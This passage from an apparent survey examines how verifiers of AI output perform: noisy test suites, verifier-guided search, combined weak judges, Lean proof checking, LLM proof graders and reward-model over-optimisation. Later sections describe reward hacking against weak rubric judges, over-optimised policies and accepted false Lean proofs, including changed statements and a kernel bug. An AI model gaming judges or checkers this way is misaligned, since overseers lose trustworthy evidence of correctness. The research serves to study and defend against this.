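Test suites can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results on repeated runs of the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Noise in the grading therefore accounts for part of any measured gap between two systems on such benchmarks.

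### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Whether tests are more reliable when the model is stronger, as the results of Stroebl and colleagues might suggest, depends on which error rate is used to measure reliability.

Two papers use the phrase "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong (1 minus the precision), which falls as models get better. Iyengar measured the false accept rate, which is the chance that the tests pass a given wrong program. Across the 17 models Iyengar compared, this rate rose with the generator's ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Iyengar presents the rise as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although the two quantities move in opposite directions.

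An example with Iyengar's lowest and highest false accept rates shows how both can be true. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are right, and the tests pass 1.5% of the wrong ones. They accept about 14 wrong programs along with the 100 right ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 programs right and the tests pass 31% of its wrong ones, 31 of the 931 accepted programs are wrong, or about 3%. The tests miss a much larger share of the strong model's mistakes, but that model makes far fewer of them.

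The 3% rate matters to someone who runs accepted programs, while the 31% rate matters to someone who wants the tests to expose a strong model's remaining faults. The 31% rate also matters to anyone planning a large search on problems that the strong model rarely solves, because right answers no longer far outnumber wrong ones there.

Selection may explain part of the rise. A strong model fails few tasks, and many of those may have poor tests. For reward models, Iyengar offers a different explanation, that the stronger model's answers score higher whether right or wrong. At a fixed score threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When he set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance. Setting a new threshold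 corrects for the higher scores but requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### Search that throws away good beginnings

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested learned verifiers in beam search, which uses them to prune partial solutions. The verifiers discussed so far judged complete answers. One kind of verifier in this study estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, both small and now old.

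On school arithmetic, search guided by the step-judging verifier beat plain sampling by over 20 percentage points with one finished solution per problem. By 16 solutions, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by the other verifier lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

Yu and colleagues traced the loss to pruning partial solutions, which plain sampling does not do. They completed each partial solution several times to test whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the system had held at least one partial solution that could succeed but later discarded all of them.

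The deficit grew as problems got harder. For DeepSeekMath with the first kind of verifier, the deficit at 32 solutions rose from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest. It reached 33 points when the training data left out the hardest level. People use guided search mainly for hard and unfamiliar problems, where these deficits were largest.

These figures measure coverage, which assumes that a perfect verifier makes the final choice among the 32 solutions. A user without an answer key has no such verifier, so the comparison at one solution is more realistic for them. That comparison favours guided search, but it overstates the advantage because guided search generated eight candidates at every step to produce its one solution, while plain sampling generated one.

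### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

An answer key is an imperfect verifier of how a model got its answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school arithmetic problems, all with final answers that matched the key. The reasoning was valid in 96, and three of the other nine were for a problem whose key was wrong. The high share of valid reasoning is reassuring, but the problems were easy.

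Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied harder problems, including competition problems from AIME and Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-Math models from 2024, with up to 72 billion parameters. Human annotators checked solutions with correct final answers and marked them as faulty if they skipped an essential step, misused a theorem, miscalculated or misread the problem. They found faulty solutions from every model and on every benchmark. Neither best-of-N nor tree search made them much rarer. GPT-4o did poorly at finding the faulty solutions.

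Coverage suffered more from this problem than the other measures because it requires only one match among N attempts, so each extra attempt gives a wrong method another chance to hit the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten thousand random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

Coverage is even more misleading on multiple-choice questions, such as the science questions in GPQA, which offer four options each. *FUSE* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers 28.3% of them correctly on the first attempt, hardly better than chance, yet has a coverage of 95.2% with 100 attempts. It reaches that coverage by guessing each of the four letters at some point, not by being able to solve 95% of the questions. The much stronger Llama-3.3-70B gets 42.9% on the first attempt but has a coverage of only 81.0%, presumably because its answers vary less.

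The gap between coverage and submitted accuracy therefore overstates what a better verifier could recover. A judge is correct to reject a worthless argument for option C, even when C is the right answer. The effect is probably smaller in the MATH experiments, where most answers are harder to guess, but with 10,000 attempts it is unlikely to be zero.

### Combining weak verifiers

The most constructive reply to these findings is that researchers have used weak verifiers and used them badly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and LLM judges. They found that simple averaging barely helped. With 100 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B, selecting by the average score of ten leading reward models gave the right answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer. The verifiers differed widely in quality, and an average gives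 the bad ones as much weight as the good ones.

Weaver instead weights each verifier by its accuracy, which it estimates almost without a key. It first turns all scores into yes-or-no votes and drops verifiers that seem uninformative. Suppose that a share p of the answers is right, and that verifier i accepts right answers with probability tᵢ and wrong ones with probability fᵢ. If two verifiers make independent errors, the chance that both accept an answer is

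p tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢfⱼ

The left-hand side of this relation, how often the two verifiers both accept, can be measured without an answer key. Each pair of verifiers gives one such equation, so 33 verifiers give 528 equations with only 66 unknown rates. Weaver finds the rates that best fit these equations and uses them to compute the probability that each answer is right. It estimates p from a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions.

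Weaver raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 68.4% to 87.7%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver closed about 82% of the gap. It helped little on AIMO 2024, a very hard set of competition problems on which right answers were rare.

The weak point is the assumption that judges make errors independently. Real judges violate it, since some wrong answers fooled six of eight judges. *FUSE* addresses this by looking, for each question, for score thresholds at which the verifiers' votes come closest to the pattern that independent errors would produce. It needs no marked answers. The table gives some of its results and the share of the gap it closed.

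| Generator and benchmark | First answer | Chosen by *FUSE* | Perfect verifier | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH-500 | 78.0% | 92.8% | 98.6% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 49.9% | 83.9% | 99.2% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | 42.9% | 66.8% | 81.0% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 28.3% | 40.5% | 95.2% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 54.3% | 100% | 5% |

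The MATH-500 results overturn the pessimistic reading of Brown and colleagues' plateau, because they show that better selection can recover most of the correct answers a search finds, at least on problems of this kind. The 18% on GPQA is partly an artefact of guessing, for the reason just given.

The small gain in the last row is harder to dismiss, because Gemini 3 Pro is by far the strongest generator in the table and its seven verifiers included GPT-5.2. The test set left out questions for which none of the 50 answers was right, so a perfect verifier would score 100%. *FUSE* gained 2.2 points, while a plain average of the verifiers did slightly worse than picking an answer at random. Combining verifiers adds little when the questions are at the limit of what the verifiers know.

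Results depend on the verifiers as well as on the difficulty of the problems. On 123 modified problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, *FUSE* raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model from 53.3% to 63.8%, and a plain average of nine verifiers did equally well. Those nine happened to be similar in strength and to make nearly independent errors, which is the favourable case in the theory of judging panels.

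Replications support the gains on MATH-500 better than those on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver reached 72.1% on GPQA. *FUSE* reran Weaver and got 66.4% on what appear to be the same questions, since the figures for the first answer and for coverage are identical. Iyengar picked the highest-scoring answers in Weaver's released data and got about 43%, worse than using a single LLM judge. On MATH-500, all three report about 93%. The disagreement on GPQA may come from the fact that Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored grouping questions by the ratio of right to wrong answers, which requires an answer key.

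Another approach is to train one verifier to read all the candidates together instead of scoring each alone. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that this improves best-of-64 accuracy in mathematics by up to 6%.

### Hard problems and recent agents

A learned verifier may contribute little on a benchmark's hard problems, and averages over the whole benchmark hide this. Bae took the 173 MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves in fewer than 30% of attempts and allowed an average of two attempts per problem. With a perfect verifier, the system solved 25.6% of them. With the best reward model in the data, set to accept 5% of wrong answers, it solved 12.6% and accepted a wrong answer on another 7.2%. When the reward model was set to accept 1% of wrong answers, it rejected 85% of right ones, and the system solved only 3.5% of the problems.

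Using a stronger model's past results to choose which problems to attempt added 2.5 points with the perfect verifier and 1.1 to 1.7 points, or 44% to 68% as much, with the best reward model. A weaker reward model kept less of the gain. On hard GPQA questions, none of the nine reward models that Bae screened separated right from wrong answers much better than chance, and the system solved about 1% of the questions, compared with 23.3% under a perfect verifier. Bae tested reward models only individually, so a combination might do better.

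The generators in most of these studies are several generations behind the best models of late 2026. The reanalyses by Iyengar and Bae are recent, but they mostly use old samples. The newest evidence comes from agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored by tests. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the runs of all the systems on the benchmark's leaderboard and found that at least one run succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks. Their LLM verifier, choosing among candidate runs, reached 86.5%. The two figures may come from different pools of runs, so the difference between them only roughly measures the gap.

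Kwok and colleagues' method addresses ties in LLM judges' scores. An ordinary judge outputs a single score, and on Terminal-Bench it gave two runs the same score 27% of the time. Their verifier instead averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a judge that splits its probability between 14 and 15 gives a different result from one that puts nearly all of it on 14. Together with a finer scale, this raised the share of pairs in which the successful run scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using three separate criteria gave 78.3%, which still left the failed run scoring higher in more than a fifth of pairs.

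The difficulty seems to persist with a newer model. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines scores that GPT-5.6 Luna gave with the same method, on 36 tasks where some of five runs succeeded and others failed. The median gap in score was 0.049, and on 14 of the tasks it was below 0.02. With gaps this small, a slight bias towards longer or tidier runs could determine which run wins.

A filter can even lower the success rate when an agent makes only one attempt per task. In Iyengar's analysis of a software-repair agent, 32.5% of single attempts were correct. Submitting only the attempts that an LLM verifier rated above 0.5 cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

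### Tasks without a key

Nobody can compute coverage for a research proposal or a persuasive essay, so the size of the generation-verification gap is unknown there. The experiments in this section can still refute the general claim that many attempts and a plausible judge are enough. Both were present on MATH-500 and GPQA, and the results ranged from excellent to worthless. Vaguer criteria are unlikely to make selection reliably easier.

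These experiments give much weaker grounds for predicting how well selection will work on a particular open-ended task. Even among tasks with answer keys, the share of the gap that *FUSE* closed ranged from 5% on Humanity's Last Exam to 97% for the larger Llama model on MMLU Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice test. Some qualities of open-ended work, such as whether a paragraph is clear, may be easier to judge than a long calculation. Good answers may also be more common in open-ended work than on benchmarks designed to be hard, which favours small searches.

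Benchmarks with answer keys are also useful for building verifiers. Developers can train reward models on problems with known answers and then test them on similar ones. Iyengar and Bae used marked answers to set thresholds, and Weaver used them to estimate how many answers were right. *FUSE* chooses answers without a key, but researchers needed one to discover that the method worked on MATH-500 and hardly worked on Humanity's Last Exam. It produced a ranking and a winner on both benchmarks. Someone who applied it to research proposals would also get a ranking and a winner, but would have no way to tell whether the method had worked.

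## Proofs checked by Lean and proofs checked by language models

The proof of a new theorem has no answer key, but Lean can check a formal version of it, and a language model can look for mistakes in a version in ordinary mathematical prose. Researchers can therefore use mathematics to compare a sound verifier with a fuzzy one on the same subject.

### What Lean's acceptance guarantees

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A person or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof, usually with commands that leave routine steps to Lean. Lean expands these commands into one expression that contains every step. Lean's kernel works out the type of this expression and accepts the proof only if the type matches the statement.

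Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. Most mathematics needs no more than three: the axiom of choice and two rules about when two things count as equal. An unfinished proof contains the placeholder "sorry", which shows up in the list as an extra axiom.

Lean's foundations are close to the usual set-theoretic ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper that translates set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. The paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory, with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

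If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and the listed axioms, provided the axioms are consistent and the checking software works correctly.

Until recently, formal checking was too slow for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days to generate. Nobody can read a proof of that length, so confidence in it depends on the correctness of the kernel and of the theorem statement at the top.

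### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

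Anyone who tried to prove this theorem would notice the mistake, as happened with the missing precondition in Ganguly and colleagues' evaluation. If a mistake instead makes a theorem too easy to prove, someone has to catch it by reading the statement and the definitions it uses.

Checking a formal statement can require a lot of reading. A Xena Project post describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and it treats the proof's existence as the best evidence that the statement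 is correct.

This is good evidence against some mistakes. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, so if the definition of one listed group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a proof is no evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that is too narrow.

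The prose description of a formal proof can also be wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind that website's claims. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. The checkers could not have detected this, because they compare a proof only with its formal statement.

A prover could also get a proof accepted by changing the statement to be proved. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes Comparator, a tool that checks a submission against a challenge file with "sorry" in place of the missing parts. In one example, the challenge requires a number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38. Any other requirement on the number would have to be included in the challenge.

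People must also decide whether a theorem matters and who deserves credit for it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof. The mathematician Steven Miller said that one of the proofs reused an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it, and another mathematician raised a similar complaint about a second result. The newsletter writer mvidmar points out that both found the problem by reading. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) also covers the dispute, which does not affect whether the theorems are true.

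### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them. An ill-formed expression in that position could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

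The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that such second checks have achieved little, and knows of no case where one caught an error the kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in nanoda, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would presumably have rejected the proof.

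De Moura's reply is convincing for this case, but the episode shows a limit of second checks. The faulty expression in the file was hidden in a form that the old version of nanoda happened to accept. Two checkers with different bugs offer strong protection against accidental errors, but less against a deliberate search for a faulty proof that both accept.

Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a running program. A second version in another programming language guards against those.

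*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

The kernel's soundness was therefore always open to doubt, and stronger AI made its flaws easier to find. But the flaw was in a specific place in the code, and one correction removed it for every future proof. An LLM judge that accepts a wrong argument can't be fixed this way, because no single line of code causes the error.

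### Why one objection can outweigh a majority

Much research mathematics still exists only in prose. OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Language models can do some of this reviewing.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that weak and strong models accept correct proofs about equally often. They differ mainly in how many wrong proofs they catch. Pessimistic verification tries to improve on this by checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check finds an error. It comes in three versions:

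- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof.
- The vertical version divides the proof into short chunks and asks the model to examine each one closely.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks.

The researchers tested these methods on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They counted only solutions with full marks as correct. With a single check, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones (inferred from the reported scores). The progressive version, with up to seven checks, accepted 85% of the correct proofs and 18% of the wrong ones. If one proof in ten were correct, the progressive version would raise the share of accepted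 proofs that are correct from 23% to 34%.

Majority voting made almost no difference in their tests. Suppose a proof contains one subtle error and each check independently has a 30% chance of finding it. A majority of seven checks finds it only 13% of the time, which is worse than a single check, and adding more checks lowers that rate further. At least one of the seven finds it 92% of the time. In a vote, four checks that found nothing outvote three that found the error, even though checks often miss errors and a concrete objection is much stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

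More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 2% chance of flagging an error in a correct proof, seven checks reject 13% of correct proofs, and 64 checks reject 73%. Pessimistic verification therefore needs a model that rarely flags errors that aren't there. In the experiments, all three versions kept improving as the compute budget grew, and the progressive version gained the most for the computation it used. The simple and progressive versions also made better use of extra computation than a single check with longer reasoning.

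Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed a sample of proofs that the human graders had marked correct and the progressive method had rejected, and found that some contained real errors.

| Model | Critical error found | Minor error found | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, about half or more of the reviewed objections pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agreement with expert marks can underestimate a good verifier. Nearly all the objections from the smallest model were unfounded, which supports the warning about false alarms.

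### Finding an error and then judging it

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms with a system called OSVERIFY, which splits the work between a *proposer* and a *validator*. The proposer examines the whole proof, its halves and its quarters, and lists possible errors in each part. The validator then receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats this judgement 16 times.

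Each proposed error is scored by the share of "serious" verdicts it receives. The proof's score is the highest score of any proposed error, and the system rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold. Repeated voting helps more here than in an overall verdict because every vote concerns the same specific claim. With one model on research-level proofs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.68 for judging whole proofs and 0.90 for judging proposed errors.

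The method is "one-sided" because it treats the loss of a valid proof as the more serious mistake. The user first sets a limit on the share of valid proofs that the system may reject, and the system then rejects as many invalid ones as it can within that limit. Experts read whatever remains. With p, t and f as in the success formula, the average number of proofs an expert must read to find a valid one is

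1 + (1 − p)f/(pt)

This is the reciprocal of the precision, so the ceiling on an automatic search is also a measure of human work.

The table gives false accept rates with gpt-oss-120b when the system may reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems with human-graded solutions. The voting method has a judge assess the whole proof 16 times and uses the best-performing threshold.

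| Benchmark | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 64% | 42% | 38% |

If one research proof in a hundred were valid, an expert with no filter would have to read about 100 proofs for each valid one. At the false accept rates in the last row, that number would fall to about 68 after voting, 45 after OSVERIFY and 40 with the trained validator. This would save a lot of time, but the expert would still have to reject almost every proof they read.

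The results may be somewhat optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to report the results. In Putnam100, the valid proofs are official solutions and the invalid ones come from AI models, so differences in style might also help a verifier. But they deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. Newer models would probably do better on these particular proofs.

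More checking helps up to a point. Dividing the proof into parts smaller than quarters brought little further benefit. Extra validator votes helped most under strict limits on rejecting valid proofs. When the system was not allowed to reject any valid research proofs, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of invalid ones it rejected from 39% to 57%. But extra votes only give a better estimate of the validator's usual verdict, and they cannot help with an error that the proposer never lists. On Hard2Verify, these unlisted errors left almost no room for a better validator to improve the results.

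### Training a proof grader

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a verifier trained to find flaws in proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues report that the system generates many candidate proofs for each problem and checks each one 64 times independently. A single Olympiad-level problem can take thousands of model calls. The developers also used an LLM verifier during training and reported results at the level of an Olympiad gold medal.

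Training such a grader requires examples of real and imaginary errors, which Nie and colleagues obtained from problems with known solutions. They counted every error that the proposer listed in a valid proof as not serious. For invalid proofs, they gave the untrained validator the reference answer and asked it five times whether each proposed error was serious. They kept the error as real if the validator said yes at least three times, and discarded it otherwise. They then used reinforcement learning to train the validator to reach the same verdicts without seeing the reference answer.

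The trained validator improved most on problems like those in its training data. Training raised the share of invalid proofs it caught, without rejecting any valid ones, from 0% to 86% on Putnam100, but only from 50% to 58% on FirstProof-Eval. Training on known solutions can therefore help a validator check proofs for new problems, although much of the benefit may not carry over to research.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

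In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results, only some of which had formal proofs. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that some of the results without formal proofs might be wrong.

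The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The Xena Project notes that none of the three had Lean code. If the proofs had been completely formalized, Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, and the two dependent papers would have had to list the missing result as an axiom or an assumption.

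The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three stem from a single mistake, and a mistake in a manuscript chosen at random would have had a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The much better reason to trust the formalised theorems is that Lean has checked every step.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Retraction Watch lists repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses among the changes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the site he suspected people would find more errors.

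Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the Xena Project found about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Still, it is easy to assume that a paper with Lean code has a formally proved main theorem, and someone had to read the files to find out which ones did not. By mid-November, nobody had systematically applied the blog's tests to the whole collection, although the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

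Nie and colleagues also ran OSVERIFY, now with frontier language models, on 11 OpenAI preprints. Each preprint claimed to solve a central problem, and some may be among the 722. OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. These papers were not a random sample, but they suggest that AI-written proofs can often contain errors that are hard to notice but repairable.

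### Errors that a reviewer can point to

Fuzzy proof graders have also contributed to new mathematics. Nie and colleagues paired OSVERIFY with an existing problem-solving agent and, without a formal checker, obtained proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, an area connected with number theory. Experts later confirmed the proofs. OSVERIFY also found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake.

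These few successes refute the idea that only a sound verifier can guide a search to important results, but they don't show how often the grader accepts wrong proofs of this difficulty. They also come from mathematics, which suits this kind of grading unusually well. A reviewer can point to a line in a proof and explain why it fails, and experts will usually agree on whether the objection is right. One serious error is enough to reject the proof.

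A reviewer of a research proposal can also point to weaknesses, but even good proposals have several, and experts may disagree about how much each one matters. A grader that rejected every proposal with a flaw would reject nearly all of them, and weighing flaws against merits requires a standard that is missing. Some parts of open-ended work, such as calculations, citations and claims about what a dataset contains, are more like proofs. For these parts, searching for specific errors is more promising than giving an overall score.

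## Experiments with learned judges

A judge of stories or medical advice has to weigh many qualities and give an overall score, because a single faulty line rarely decides whether an answer is good. A search or training run then raises that score. Since 2021, researchers have tested how far the quality of the answers rises with it.

### From an answer to a score

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the output that predicts the next word with one that gives a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. If the model scores the two answers r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability

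1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a lead of two points to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, so a score of 3 alone does not show whether an answer is good.

A rubric judge needs no such training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict. With an analytic rubric, it grades each of several dimensions. With an atomic rubric, it judges yes-or-no criteria, and a program turns its verdicts into a weighted sum.

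*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of that sum that also gives credit for each fault an answer avoids. In the earlier example, with merits worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −2, an empty answer earns 2 of the 10 available points because it avoids the fault. All the weights in the paper's own data were positive, so no answer earned credit this way.

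### Early experiments on over-optimisation

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) tested best-of-N on school arithmetic with GPT-3 models. The researchers drew 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each as right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. The method raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

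With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions to rank, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more solutions that fool the verifier.

They could see the fall because they had an answer key. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, and human ratings were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

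The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. With the starting score set to 0, the gold score follows

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

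Here α reflects the benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The best-of-N formula came from searches with up to 1,000 candidates and then held in a new test with up to 60,000.

The formulas imply that overshooting the optimum does much less harm in test-time search than in training. In best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, but d² equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows very slowly. If the peak came at 100 candidates, the gain would not disappear until about five million. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run three times as long as the optimum could therefore leave the model worse than it was at the start.

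When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by the small model's score instead of by distance, reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score than best-of-N before it declined. In their setup, a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the trade-off.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. The gold model was itself a learned judge, so the results leave out any difference between its labels and what people want. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4 for the final scoring and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

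### Newer and stronger judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much extra preference data helps. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they searched over up to 8,192 candidates per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached at any search size.

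This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. The reason is simple in their model, where the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers. Even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If a share p of answers suits it, the average gain is at most

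σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

If every answer in the data suited the prompt (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise this limit by only about 37%. The limit followed roughly the same growth law when random noise flipped a third of the labels. More data of the same kind therefore seems an inefficient way to make a reward model safe for large searches. However, the experiment used no human raters and simulated training by reweighting existing answers.

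Mahmoud and colleagues did train models, and their results show how much the quality of the judge can matter. In their experiment with medical rubrics, described earlier, a weak judge credited more and more criteria that the answers did not meet. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, and the main model they trained was Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did the final scoring, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

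On science questions, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge but stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of health conversations. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316, and its score was still rising when training ended.

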